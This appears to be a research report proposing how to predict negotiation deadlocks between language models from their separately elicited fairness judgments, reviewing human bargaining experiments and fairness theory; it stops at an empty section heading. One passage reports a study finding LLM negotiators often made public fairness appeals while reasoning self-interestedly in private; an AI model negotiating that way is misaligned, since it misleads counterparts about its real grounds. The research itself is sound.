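# Predicting bargaining impasses between language models from their separately stated fairness judgments

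## What is being predicted, and from what?

A bargaining impasse is a negotiation that ends without agreement even though some agreement would have left both sides better off. Strikes and lawsuits are familiar examples. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) call the cause of impasse a major unsolved riddle in the social sciences. Large language models, the text-producing programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can negotiate with one another on behalf of people or firms, and they can also reach an impasse. One possible cause is that the two models disagree about what deal would be fair. If that is right, a researcher could ask each model separately, before bargaining starts, which division it considers fair, and use the difference between their answers to predict which pairs will reach an impasse.

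The method comes from experiments with people. No published study appears to have applied the whole method to language models, though several are relevant to one step of it. This report uses "judgment" to mean a model's answer to a question about fairness, without assuming anything about what produced the answer.

### A sum to divide

Bargaining theory starts from the situation Nash considered in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), in which two individuals can work together to their mutual benefit in more than one way. If only one beneficial arrangement were available, they would presumably adopt it, but with several, each may prefer a different one. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000) describes the parties as sharing an interest in co-operating but having opposed interests over how to do so.

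In *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, for example, Gächter and Riedl (2003) paired students in Vienna anonymously and had each pair act as the heads of two departments in a firm with a salary budget of 2490 points. Both students took a quiz of sixteen general-knowledge questions. The one who did better earned a claim to 1660 points, and the other earned a claim to 830. A claim is an amount that a party has earned or been promised, and that may no longer be payable in full. The pair then rolled two dice, with a one-in-twelve chance that the firm would pay both claims in full. Otherwise the budget shrank to 2050 points (about 15 euros), which was 440 less than the two claims combined.

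The firm in the story did not say how to share the smaller budget. The two people had fifteen minutes to agree on a split over a computer network, where they could make any proposal they liked and attach messages to it. If they agreed, each received the agreed amount; otherwise, each received only the fee for showing up.

A side's disagreement payoff is what it gets when there is no deal, and in this experiment it was zero for both sides. Counting only whole points, there are 2049 ways to divide 2050 points that leave both people with something, and both would do better under any of them than with no deal. Any failure to agree is therefore an impasse. That would not hold with other disagreement payoffs. If each department head had an outside offer of 1100 points, they would need 2200 between them, more than the 2050 available, and walking away would be sensible. If the outside offers were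 900 points each, some deals would be worth making, but only those that gave the holder of the larger claim between 900 and 1150. A study of impasse has to fix the disagreement payoffs in advance, or it will count some reasonable refusals as failures.

Self-interest rules out very few divisions in the 2050-point case. A party convinced that the other will accept nothing below 1440 is better off taking the remaining 610 than nothing, and the same reasoning works for any other figure. The two sides were also equally strong, since either could block a deal and each lost everything by doing so. After the budget shrank, people could still appeal to the claims, but the claims gave nobody any power over the outcome.

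### Four answers that all sound fair

Economists have extensively studied how much the person with the larger claim should receive when claims exceed what is available, usually in bankruptcies, where a firm's assets do not cover its debts. Gächter and Riedl (2004), in *Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims*, compared four rules from or related to this literature. The rules give the following amounts when the claims are 1660 and 830 and 2050 points are available.

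| Rule | Larger claimant gets | Smaller claimant gets | Larger claimant's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1025 | 1025 | 50.0% |
| Constrained equal awards | 1220 | 830 | 59.5% |
| Proportional split | 1367 | 683 | 66.7% |
| Equal losses | 1440 | 610 | 70.2% |

The equal split ignores the claims and halves the budget. Constrained equal awards also aims at equal amounts, but it pays nobody more than their claim: half the budget would give the smaller claimant 1025 points against a claim of 830, so the rule stops at 830 and passes the rest to the other side. The proportional split pays every claim at the same rate, which here is 2050/2490, or about 82%. Equal losses takes the shortfall of 440 and deducts half of it, 220 points, from each claim. (Its full name is constrained equal losses, because it never pushes anyone below zero; with these claims that limit plays no part.)

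Under each of the last three rules, a party's payment depends on its claim c and a number λ, chosen so that the payments add up to the budget. Constrained equal awards pays the smaller of c and λ, the proportional split pays λ times c, and equal losses pays c minus λ, or zero if that is negative. In the example, λ is 1220, 0.823 and 220 respectively.

Gächter and Riedl observe that each of the four rules makes something equal, whether the amounts received, the fraction of each claim met or the points lost. Two negotiators can therefore both argue sincerely from equality and still be 20 percentage points apart. The rules disagree here because the claims are unequal. If the claims were equal, all four rules would award each side 1025 points. When Gächter and Riedl ran a version without claims, every agreement was an equal split. A test of whether fairness judgments predict impasse therefore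 needs a case like the 2050-point one, in which reasonable principles give different amounts.

Separately built AI systems might also clash in this kind of case. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) imagine two companies that each train a system to negotiate for them and deploy it without consulting the other. The systems may then have incompatible principles for choosing among deals, which the paper calls normative disagreement. Full information about everyone's payoffs would not remove this disagreement, because one agent can regard as unfair exploitation an outcome that another considers fair and cooperative (*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, 2022).

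### From a question to a forecast

Just before bargaining began, Gächter and Riedl privately asked each subject which division of the salaries would be fair from the "vantage point of a non-involved neutral arbitrator". Subjects had to give two exact amounts, not ranges, that added up to 2050 points. They were also told that no other participant would see their answers. Gächter and Riedl adapted the question from a 1995 experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer.

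The fairness judgments need to be exact amounts, which convert directly into shares. An answer such as "the better performer deserves somewhat more" fits three of the four rules in the table and can't be subtracted from another answer.

With language models the procedure would run as follows.

1. Open a fresh conversation with each model, describe the quiz, the claims and the reduced budget, and ask the arbitrator question without giving the model a side. Since a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, ask several times and take an average.
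2. Decide which model will represent which claimant, and compute the fairness gap, the number that the next part of this section defines.
3. Open new conversations, tell each model which claimant it represents, let the two negotiate under a fixed limit on time or turns, and record whether they agree.
4. Do this for many pairs of models and many cases, and check whether impasses occur more often where the gap was larger.

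The first step produces a neutral judgment, which is the split a model calls fair when asked as an outsider with no stake. An own-side judgment is the split it calls fair after learning which party it is. The wording of the question does not determine which of the two a researcher gets. In the main part of the Vienna experiment, the question asked for an outsider's view, but people already knew who had won the quiz when they answered, so they gave own-side judgments. In a control arm with another 22 pairs, the same question came before the quiz, when nobody could know their side. Only the answers people gave knowing their side were related to how they then bargained.

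Researchers have reason to want both neutral and own-side judgments. Gächter and Riedl (2004) argue that studying normative views requires impartial respondents, since people with money at stake tend to mix what is right with what benefits them. A neutral judgment is therefore the better guide to the principle a model applies, though an own-side judgment may better predict what it will ask for. The two can also lead to different forecasts for the same pairing. If a model negotiates against a copy of itself, the two neutral judgments should match apart from chance variation, so the forecast is no dispute over fairness. The own-side judgments could still diverge if the model favours whichever party it represents.

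Researchers ask the models about fairness in separate conversations because an appeal to fairness made while bargaining is also a bargaining tactic. In Vienna, the quiz winners who made an opening offer had privately judged 66.7% to be their fair share but asked for 71.6%. The losers who made an opening offer had privately judged 61.1% to be the winner's fair share but offered 52.4%. Inferring their fairness judgments from those offers would have overstated how much they disagreed.

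Models seem to do something similar. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of simulated bargaining between buyers and sellers in supply chains, reports that about 56% of the classified turns combined a public appeal to fairness with self-interested private reasoning. Another language model did the classifying, so the figure depends on that model's accuracy. The buyers and sellers also had private information, which gave them more to conceal than two department heads who both know the claims and the budget. Still, if the true rate is anywhere near that high, what a model says about fairness during a negotiation is a poor guide to what it would call fair if it had no stake in the answer.

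Asking after the bargaining has a different problem, because the answers may reflect the result. Gächter and Riedl mention a 1991 experiment in which Binmore, Morgan, Shaked and Sutton asked subjects after play what they thought was fair. The subjects' answers were close to what was strategically best for them. A judgment that depends on the outcome cannot be used to predict it, even if the two agree closely. Questioning both models in one shared conversation would also be a mistake, because the second could adopt the first one's figure and hide a difference that would reappear later.

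Asking for a fairness judgment before a negotiation is less likely to influence a language model than a person. A person who has just written down that 67% is fair remembers that answer while negotiating, and Gächter and Riedl suspect that knowing one's position while answering helped to commit their subjects to what they had said. A model in a new conversation normally has no access to the earlier one, so its answer should not affect how it negotiates. But if stated judgments forecast human behaviour partly because people feel bound by their own statements, they may forecast less well for a model that has no record of having made them.

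### The fairness gap and its sign

The fairness gap is the first party's fair share according to that party's own model, minus the first party's fair share according to the second party's model. The two judgments are comparable because both concern the first party's share. For example, if the first party is the larger claimant, and one model's answer is the proportional split and the other's is an equal split, then their figures for the larger claimant's share are 67% and 50% respectively.

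If the 67% model represents the larger claimant, the gap is 67 − 50 = 17 percentage points. If each side asks for its fair share according to its model, the larger claimant asks for 67% of the budget and the smaller claimant asks for 50%. These demands total 117%, which is roughly 350 points more than the 2050 available.

If the same two models swap sides, the 50% model represents the larger claimant and asks for half. The 67% model represents the smaller claimant and, by its own standard, asks for only 33%. The demands add up to 83%, leaving 17% of the budget unclaimed. The gap is 50 − 67 = −17.

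The gap equals the excess exactly. If the first party's model assigns the first party a share of f₁ and the second party's model assigns the first party f₂, the demands are f₁ and 100 − f₂. They sum to 100 + (f₁ − f₂), or 100 plus the gap. A positive gap is therefore the amount by which two fair-minded demands exceed the budget, and the size of a negative gap is the amount they leave unclaimed. Gächter and Riedl used the same subtraction and read a negative value as an absence of tension between the two people.

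Two models can therefore disagree about fairness without being in conflict. The models in the example disagree by 17 points in both arrangements, but in one arrangement each would concede more than the other would ask for. A researcher who recorded only the size of the difference would put both arrangements in the same category and could miss a real effect by averaging over them. Keeping the sign also gives a more specific prediction, that the same two models should deadlock more often in one arrangement than in the other. Researchers can test this with a role swap, in which the pair bargains again with sides exchanged.

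The two sides can still reach agreement when the gap is positive. With a gap of 17 percentage points, they could meet halfway, at 58.5% for the larger claimant, or about 1199 points against 851. Each would then receive 8.5 percentage points less than its model judged fair, but far more than the zero it would get without a deal. The gap can produce an impasse only if at least one side would rather get nothing than accept a shortfall of some size.

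## Why would two different ideas of fairness stop a deal that benefits both sides?

A party that cares only about its own payoff has no reason to refuse a deal that pays more than its disagreement payoff. Economists use the ultimatum game to test whether people behave this way. In the game, a proposer offers a division of some money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing, yet many people refuse low offers. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* reports that almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers refused 30% of the money. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, cites a study in which responders accepted 96% of $5 offers out of $10, 79% of $4 offers, 45% of $3 offers and 20% of $1 offers.

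Some people will give up money to avoid a division they dislike. Whether two such people deadlock depends on what each considers fair and on what makes them refuse. There are several theories about why people refuse.

### Unfairness as a cost

Birkeland and Tungodden (2014), in *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, treat an unfair deal as one that carries a cost on top of the money. In their main example, a party's utility from a deal is

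u = x − β(x − s)²

Here x is the fraction of the sum that the party receives, and s is the fraction it considers fair for itself. β is the weight it puts on fairness, with zero meaning that it cares only about money. If the parties reach no deal, utility is zero. Because the formula squares the distance from the fair share, the penalty is small for slight departures and grows quickly for larger ones.

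A party that considers 75% of the money fair and has β = 8 gets a utility of 0.60 − 8 × 0.15² = 0.42 from a 60% share, so it accepts. At 50% its utility is 0.50 − 8 × 0.25² = 0, and at 40% it is −0.58, so the party would rather have nothing than 40%.

The lowest acceptable share in general comes from setting u to zero and taking the smaller solution:

x_L = (1 + 2βs − √(1 + 4βs)) / 2β

A deal is possible only if the two sides' lowest acceptable shares add up to no more than 100%. Birkeland and Tungodden illustrate how this can fail with two executives dividing a bonus. The first produced four times as much as the second, but the second's product sold at twelve times the price, so the second's output was worth three times as much. If the first executive thinks only the amount produced should count, they will consider 80% their fair share. If the second thinks market value should count, they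 will consider 75% theirs. With β = 8 on both sides, the first needs at least 54% and the second at least 50%. That adds up to 104%, so every possible split is worse than no deal for at least one of them.

The same thing happens with any positive fairness gap if both weights are high enough. However the parties split the money, their shortfalls add up to at least the gap, so at least one party falls short by half the gap or more. As β rises, the lowest share each party will accept approaches the share it considers fair, and eventually neither will accept a shortfall of half the gap. Birkeland and Tungodden prove this for a whole class of utility functions that includes the formula above.

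They also prove that a deal always exists when the gap is zero, however large the weights are, because both parties accept the split they both consider fair. Caring strongly about fairness is therefore not enough to cause an impasse. They set negative gaps aside as rare because people tend to judge in their own favour, but a role swap can produce such gaps between language models. Negative gaps also leave room for a deal.

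Birkeland and Tungodden regard β = 8 as realistic, since two earlier studies of people imply average weights of 6.0 and 7.7. But the executives' gap was 55 percentage points, so the next table shows how much a party would have to care about fairness before a more ordinary gap caused an impasse. It applies the formula to the 17-point gap from the salary case, where the larger claimant thinks its fair share is 67% and the smaller claimant thinks its own is 50%.

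| Weight on fairness (β, both sides) | Least the larger claimant accepts | Least the smaller claimant accepts | Possible deals (larger claimant's share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.0% | 19.1% | 29.0% to 80.9% |
| 8 | 43.6% | 30.5% | 43.6% to 69.5% |
| 30 | 53.6% | 38.6% | 53.6% to 61.4% |
| 70 | 57.9% | 42.2% | none |

The formula rules out every deal only when β reaches about 69, roughly nine times the higher of the two human averages. So at ordinary human weights, it predicts no impasse when one side favors a proportional split and the other an equal one. If people do deadlock over gaps of this size, either a few of them care far more about fairness than the average, or the squared term penalizes small shortfalls too little, or something other than a dislike of unfairness is preventing a deal.

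In Birkeland's own bargaining experiment, some pairs were slow to agree, but all of them settled in the end. Participants typed text for ten minutes at a high or a low price per word, then made alternating offers over their combined earnings, which shrank by 4% with every refusal. Only 1 of 15 negotiations ran past five rounds when both members of a pair had the same output and price, compared with 22 of 97 when they differed in one or the other. Five refusals reduced the earnings by about 18%, so the slow pairs lost money by disagreeing. Some of these negotiations would have counted as impasses under the fixed limit on turns that a study of language models would need.

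Responders may also care about more than the size of their share. Yudkowsky cites an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher in which responders were much more willing to accept $2 out of $10 when they knew that the proposer could not offer more. The formula doesn't include what else the proposer could have done, so it can explain this result only if the rule against higher offers changed what responders considered fair.

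Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) go further and argue that refusals come from spite rather than moral concern. In their theoretical model, a responder refuses positive offers if and only if it has some degree of spite, meaning it wants the other side to have less. If that is correct, two language models without spite could give very different answers about fairness and still settle. A researcher who asked only about fairness would then wrongly predict an impasse.

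### A simpler condition

A cut-off is easier to work with than a utility function. The following threshold version is a simplification of the theory above. Suppose that each party has a tolerance, which is how far below its fair share it will go before it prefers no deal. The first party accepts anything from f₁ − t₁ upwards, where f₁ is its fair share according to its own model and t₁ is its tolerance. The second party's fair share is 100 − f₂, so it accepts anything from 100 − f₂ − t₂ upwards. Both can be satisfied only if these minimums add up to 100 or less, which simplifies to

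f₁ − f₂ ≤ t₁ + t₂

The left side is the fairness gap. A deal exists only if the gap is no larger than the two tolerances added together.

With the 17-percentage-point gap and tolerances of 5 percentage points each, the larger claimant needs 62% and the smaller claimant needs 45%, which add up to 107%, so there is no deal. With tolerances of 10 percentage points each, the larger claimant needs 57% and the smaller claimant needs 40%, so both accept any split that gives the larger claimant between 57% and 60%. In the 2050-point case, that range is about 60 points wide.

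Whether a deal exists depends only on the sum of the two sides' tolerances. A party with no tolerance can still reach agreement if the other side will accept 17 points less than its fair share, though that side then bears the entire shortfall.

Birkeland and Tungodden's formula implies a tolerance of s − x_L. At β = 8, this is about 23 points for a claimant who considers 67% fair and about 20 for one who considers 50% fair. Under this formula, a party with the same β will accept a larger shortfall from a large fair share than from a small one, so tolerance measured in one case may not apply to another.

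When the condition holds, an acceptable deal exists, but the parties still have to find it. If they open at 67% and 50% and have only a few turns, they could easily miss a window three percentage points wide. Some impasses will therefore happen even when the gap is smaller than the combined tolerance. A fairness question also doesn't measure tolerance, so two models that both answer 67% could differ widely in the deals they would accept.

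### Refusing some of the time

A negotiator may also refuse an unfair deal because of what accepting it would encourage. Birkeland and Tungodden show how stubbornness can help a negotiator, assuming that the parties settle on the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over no deal. A party getting less than its fair share then does better if it cares more about fairness or considers a larger share fair. A negotiator who could fake either one would gain, at least against a party that wasn't doing the same.

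Yudkowsky's proposal aims to remove that incentive without causing too many failures. Refusing every offer below the fair amount would be too strict, because two parties who put the fair amount at $5 and $4.99 would get nothing. Accepting every offer would invite the other side to offer very little. His suggestion is to accept unfair offers with a probability just low enough that making them does not pay. In a $10 game where the responder considers $5 fair for each, it accepts a lower offer of q dollars with probability

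p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

The fraction is what the responder considers fair for the proposer, divided by what the proposer is trying to keep. The exponent makes p slightly smaller than the fraction. If the proposer offers $4 and tries to keep $6, the responder accepts about 83% of the time. The proposer then gets about $4.98 on average, slightly less than the $5 it could have had by offering an even split.

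The same rule applies to the salary case. Suppose the larger claimant demands 67% and the smaller claimant considers 50% fair for the larger one. The smaller claimant accepts slightly less than 50/67 of the time, or just under 75%. About a quarter of such negotiations therefore fail, and the larger claimant's average share is just under 50%, so it gains nothing by demanding 67%.

The failure rate is roughly the fairness gap divided by the demand, which here is 17/67, or about 25%. The rate therefore depends on who makes the last offer, even though the gap is 17 points either way. If the smaller claimant makes the final demand, it asks for 50%, while the larger claimant considers 33% a fair share for the smaller one. The larger claimant accepts about 33/50 of the time, so about 34% of negotiations fail.

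People also refuse more often as offers get worse, but their refusal rate rises faster than under Yudkowsky's rule. At $4, 79% of people accept, compared with 83% under the rule. At $3, 45% accept, compared with about 71%. People may be following a harsher version of the same idea. Or each person may have a fixed cut-off, and acceptance declines gradually across the group because the cut-offs differ. The group figures alone can't separate the two explanations.

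Yudkowsky's earlier post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), involved no randomness. It recommended accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also ends up with less than its fair amount. In a reply, Stuart Armstrong proposed that each side receive what the other considers fair for it. In the salary case, the larger claimant would get 50% and the smaller one 33%, and the remaining 17%, equal to the gap between their fairness judgments, would go to waste. Random refusal wastes more, about 25% of the total on average. Critics in the discussion pointed out that under Armstrong's rule a party loses nothing by understating what the other side deserves, so a slightly spiteful party would do so. If negotiators followed such a rule, they would always reach a deal, and a study that counted only impasses would miss the value lost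 to their disagreement about fairness.

Random refusal has practical problems too. It discourages unfair demands only if the other side knows about it in advance. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who told a boss beforehand that an average performance rating would mean a 90% chance of staying, then rolled a ten-sided die after receiving that rating. A commenter objected that an announcement would not influence a proposer who had already committed to a low offer. The refusal also has to be final. If the larger claimant could repeat the 67% demand once after a refusal, and the smaller claimant drew again at random, the chance of acceptance would rise from 75% to about 94%.

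These posts describe how an ideal negotiator should behave but do not test whether language models behave that way. A model's refusals could look random because its answers vary from run to run, even if it has no policy of discouraging unfair demands.

### Agents built on different principles

In every failure described so far, a party turned down a deal. Stastny and colleagues studied agents that could fail to reach a deal even though neither would rather have gone without one.

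Normative disagreement here means a mismatch between the welfare functions that two separately trained agents follow. A welfare function scores an outcome by combining both sides' payoffs. A utilitarian function adds the payoffs, an egalitarian one takes the smaller payoff, and the Nash function multiplies the two sides' gains over no deal. All of these are impartial, meaning that swapping the two players' payoffs leaves the score unchanged. The definition therefore excludes plain greed. For example, the second player may prefer payoffs of (1, 11) to (15, 10), but no impartial welfare function scores (1, 11) higher.

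In a symmetric game, all impartial functions give the same answer, such as tossing a coin to decide who gets the better outcome. When the players' positions differ, the functions can give different answers, as the rules for dividing the salary budget did.

Stastny and colleagues tested this effect on small programs trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards. In one game, two players repeatedly choose between options B and S at the same time, and get nothing if their choices differ. The total payoff is larger if both choose B, but the worse-off player does better if both choose S. Agents trained together did well. Separately trained agents did slightly worse if they followed the same welfare function and much worse if they followed different ones. In games with a single obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, separate training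 typically did little harm.

In the B-or-S game, the agents fail because they choose different options, regardless of which side wants more. If the utilitarian agent always plays B and the egalitarian agent always plays S, both get zero, even if they swap positions. Refusals over fairness should disappear in the arrangement where the gap is negative, but these mismatches would persist.

Stastny and colleagues reduced the problem with what they call norm-adaptive policies, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Their version gives an agent a set of welfare functions instead of one. If the agent detects that its counterpart is following a different welfare function, it chooses again from its own set. It punishes only behaviour it classifies as cheating. In the B-or-S game, coordination then failed only when the two agents' sets had no function in common.

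However, a flexible agent can be exploited. An agent willing to follow either a utilitarian or an inequality-averse function ends up following the inequality-averse one whenever it meets an agent that accepts nothing else. Each developer therefore has a reason to deploy a rigid agent and let the other side adapt, but two rigid agents with different principles will fail to reach a deal. Stastny and colleagues found no way to remove this tradeoff between avoiding failure and avoiding exploitation.

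These experiments date from 2021 and are now mainly of historical interest. The agents knew each other's rewards, were trained for only one game and could not discuss what to do. Language models can make an offer in words and the other side can accept it, which removes much of the difficulty of choosing the same option at the same time. The tradeoff still applies, because a model that readily adopts the other side's principle will reach more agreements but get less from them.

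In a more recent experiment, *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) gave language models conflicting principles. They had pairs of agents running on Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 debate for three rounds how to allocate scarce hospital resources. They steered one agent towards an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or egalitarianism, by giving it relevant texts. The other had no such guidance, or had instructions or documents that favoured certain demographic groups over medical need. Each agent submitted its own final allocation, so the experiment measured how far the agents influenced each other and provides no rate of impasse. The steered agents did not consistently follow their framework, which suggests that instructions may not reliably create a fairness gap.

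### What to expect as the gap grows

If parties have fixed tolerances, fairness should cause an impasse whenever the gap exceeds their combined tolerance, and never when it is smaller. Because tolerances differ, the impasse rate across many pairs would rise gradually as the gap widens. Suppose combined tolerances are spread evenly between 10 and 30 points. Fairness would then deadlock no pairs at a gap of 5 points, 35% of pairs at 17 points, and all pairs beyond 30.

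Random refusal predicts that impasses become more common as soon as one side demands more than the other considers fair for it. If the other side considers 50% fair, about 9% of negotiations should fail when the demand is 55%, and about 25% when it is 67%. The two theories are therefore easiest to tell apart when the gap is small. Repeating the same negotiation many times also helps, because a fixed tolerance should give nearly the same result every time, while random refusal should give a mixture of deals and impasses.

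If the parties care little about fairness, the gap between their judgments should not affect whether they agree. Language models sometimes seem to fit this description. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that they negotiate conservatively and accept most offers. In *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) found that models' choices in the ultimatum game ranged from maximising their own payoff to human-like and unusually generous behaviour, depending on the stakes and on whether the opponent was a person or an AI. They also found that the generous offers reflected concern that the other side might refuse, so a model can offer an equal split without considering it fair. The same model could therefore fit different theories in different settings.

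A flat result over a modest gap would be hard to interpret, because Birkeland and Tungodden's formula predicts no impasse at 17 points even for parties with ordinary human concern for fairness. A researcher would need much larger gaps, closer to the 55 points that separated the two executives, to tell whether models are indifferent to fairness or just tolerate modest gaps.

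## Have people's private fairness judgments predicted their failed negotiations?

Researchers began testing this on people in the early 1990s. In most of the experiments, negotiators learned which side they were on, privately wrote down what they thought a neutral outsider would call fair, and then bargained. Pairs whose answers were further apart usually took longer to agree. The evidence that they also failed more often comes mainly from one simulated lawsuit. The best-documented predictor in that lawsuit was each side's forecast of what a judge would award, which is not quite a judgment of fairness.

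### Long strikes over a fair wage

The idea that people's views of fairness depend on their side goes back to a 1979 questionnaire by Messick and Sentis, which Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) describe in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*. Participants said what a person should get for ten hours of work if another person had got $25 for seven. The average answer was $35.24 among people who imagined themselves as the ten-hour worker and $30.29 among those who imagined themselves as the seven-hour worker. The first figure is close to the $35.71 that equal hourly pay would give, while the second is about halfway between that and paying both workers $25.

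Participants in that study did not have to reach an agreement, but those in Thompson and Loewenstein's study had to bargain. The researchers paired 42 business students as the union and the management of a small steel firm, and gave both sides the same five-page case. Before bargaining, each student wrote down a "fair wage from the vantage point of a neutral third party". The pair then exchanged written wage offers once per simulated day, without speaking. If the offers overlapped, the pair settled at the midpoint. After two days without a deal, a strike began, and its cost to both sides grew faster the longer it lasted. Course grades depended on how well students did against others in the same role.

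Students playing the union thought $10.61 was fair on average, and those playing management thought $10.46. Under the case's payoff formulas, that 15-cent gap was worth $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to management. The average strike lasted 7.4 days. A seven-day strike cost the union $595,000, about what the gap was worth to the union, and cost management $1,435,000, nearly twice what the gap was worth to management.

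Strikes were longer in pairs with a larger fairness gap. The fitted equation was

strike days = 5.4 + 13.6 × gap in dollars

so every extra ten cents of disagreement went with about 1.4 more days of strike. The gap accounted for 24% of the variation in strike length. But the equation also predicts a strike of 5.4 days when the two sides agree completely about the fair wage. Only about two of the 7.4 days in the average strike go with the average gap, and the rest must have other causes.

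Thompson and Loewenstein then ran a larger experiment with 90 pairs, who bargained over teachers' salaries between $24,000 and $26,000. This time half the pairs answered the fairness question before bargaining and half answered it afterwards. The salaries that the two sides judged fair were $355 apart on average when they answered beforehand, with the teachers' side naming the higher figure, and $170 apart when they answered afterwards. The correlation between this gap and the length of the strike was 0.50 when the question came first and 0.07 when it came last, so only the earlier answers helped explain the strikes.

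Some results from the same experiment don't fit the idea that larger gaps cause longer strikes. Half the pairs read about events of the previous year, some favourable to the teachers and some to the school board. Teachers who read this considered $25,273 fair, compared with $25,122 among teachers who did not, yet the pairs with more information did not have longer strikes. The relative cost of a strike also affected the gap, which averaged $404 when striking cost the board more and $164 when it cost the teachers more. Strike length did not differ between these two groups either.

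Thompson and Loewenstein conclude that extra information can worsen a dispute. Their data on fairness judgments support this better than their data on strikes. The changes in the gap may have been too small to change strike length detectably, since teachers with the same information already differed by hundreds of dollars. Alternatively, stubbornness might explain the correlation, if stubborn people both name one-sided figures and hold out longer. Changing what they consider fair would then not shorten the strike.

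Selective memory may partly explain why people on opposite sides disagreed. When Thompson and Loewenstein unexpectedly asked negotiators to list facts from the case, the negotiators recalled on average 4.2 that supported their own side and 3.5 that supported the other. They did not rate the facts supporting their own side as more important.

Neither experiment could end in deadlock, so the results measure how long people took to agree. After 20 days of strike, the rules imposed a wage, which was management's last offer in the steel case and the midpoint of the last two offers in the school case.

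### A lawsuit over a motorcycle accident

Loewenstein and several colleagues studied failed negotiations in a series of experiments using a simulated lawsuit based on a real Texas case. A motorcyclist is suing a car driver for $100,000. The two players, one as plaintiff and one as defendant, read the same 27 pages of testimony. Each guesses what a judge who read the same pages awarded, with a reward for accuracy, and says what settlement would be fair. They then have 30 minutes to settle by exchanging sealed bids every five minutes. Each round without a settlement costs each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they never settle, the defendant pays the judge's actual award, $30,560, and each side has spent $25,000 on fees.

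Going to the judge therefore left the plaintiff with $5,560 and cost the defendant $55,560. Any immediate settlement between those two amounts would have left both better off, so every failure to settle was an impasse.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that in the first of these experiments, published in 1993, pairs were less likely to settle the more each side's judgment favoured itself. It also reports that across the series, plaintiffs predicted awards almost twice as large as defendants did. But the correlation between one-sided judgments and impasse, like the correlation with strikes, may arise because some people are more stubborn than others.

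*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer, dealt with this by varying when people learned their side. Autor (2006) describes the procedure in the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. One group learned whether they were the plaintiff or the defendant, read the testimony, guessed the award, stated a fair settlement "from the vantage point of a neutral third party", and then bargained. The other group learned their side only after reading the testimony and giving both figures, just before they bargained.

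The two arms differed in whether people learned their side before or after reading the evidence. Everyone knew their side by the time they bargained, the payoffs were the same, and stubborn people should have been equally common in both arms. The researchers expected the timing to matter because it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate afterwards.

Pairs who knew their sides while reading reached an impasse more often. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019), a later replication, confirms this. Autor adds that when the pairs learned their sides no longer seems to matter once the analysis accounts for how far apart the two sides' perceptions were. One would expect this if the timing affected settlement by pushing people's perceptions apart.

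Babcock and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias. They gave the same lawsuit to 49 pairs of business students, all of whom knew their side from the start. In 23 of the pairs, both students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

| | No list (26 pairs) | Listed weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's predicted award minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
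| Legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The ten pairs that failed to settle had made predictions $41,800 apart on average, compared with $6,562 for the 39 pairs that settled. These averages combine both arms, and nine of the ten failures came from the arm without the list, so the list itself might explain part of the difference, but not a large part. The published averages imply that, in the arm without the list, the failed pairs were more than $37,000 apart on average and the pairs that settled were less than $14,000 apart. This holds if the gap in the other arm's single failure was at most $80,000 in either direction, the range that the researchers plotted. No other result in this literature connects a disagreement measured beforehand so clearly with deadlock, though this one rests on only nine failures.

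In the arm that listed weaknesses, the gap no longer predicted how long pairs took to settle. The average gap was small, but the published standard errors imply that gaps varied even more from pair to pair than in the other arm, so the result can't be explained by all the pairs agreeing. If the gaps followed a bell curve, about seven of the 23 plaintiffs expected at least $20,000 more than their opponents did, but only one pair failed to settle.

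So the list seems to have both removed the systematic bias and made the remaining disagreements less harmful. A person who has just written down the flaws in their own case may be less sure of their figure and more willing to settle for less. In the theory's threshold condition, this would be a higher tolerance, which a fairness question would not detect. Babcock and colleagues also acknowledge that people in experiments sometimes respond to cues about what the researcher wants, and a request to list the weaknesses in one's own case is a fairly strong cue.

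In an earlier experiment that Babcock and colleagues mention, merely telling people about the bias did not make them settle more often. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to consider themselves immune.

### Predicting the judge is not the same as judging fairness

These lawsuit results concern predictions of the judge's award. Those predictions matter to someone who cares only about money, because the award determines what happens if the two sides don't settle.

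Suppose the plaintiff expects the judge to award P and the defendant expects D. Before any fees have accrued, the plaintiff expects to get P − $25,000 by refusing every offer, and the defendant expects to pay D + $25,000. Both expect to gain from settling unless P exceeds D by more than $50,000. This margin shrinks as they bargain, because settling can't recover fees already spent. After one failed round, settling can save the two sides only $40,000 between them, and by the last round it can save them nothing. At that point, if P exceeds D at all, there is no settlement that both would prefer.

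The average gap among the failed pairs was $41,800. Two people who cared only about getting the best deal could easily have failed with a gap of that size if they did not settle in the first round. Self-serving bias could still be the cause, but by making people optimistic about the judge rather than reluctant to accept an unfair deal.

People in these experiments also stated a fair settlement, and someone who has interpreted the evidence in their own favour will probably name one-sided figures for both. The two explanations are therefore hard to separate in the lawsuit, but easier to separate when both sides know exactly what they will get without a deal, as in the Vienna salary experiment.

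### A replication with a smaller effect

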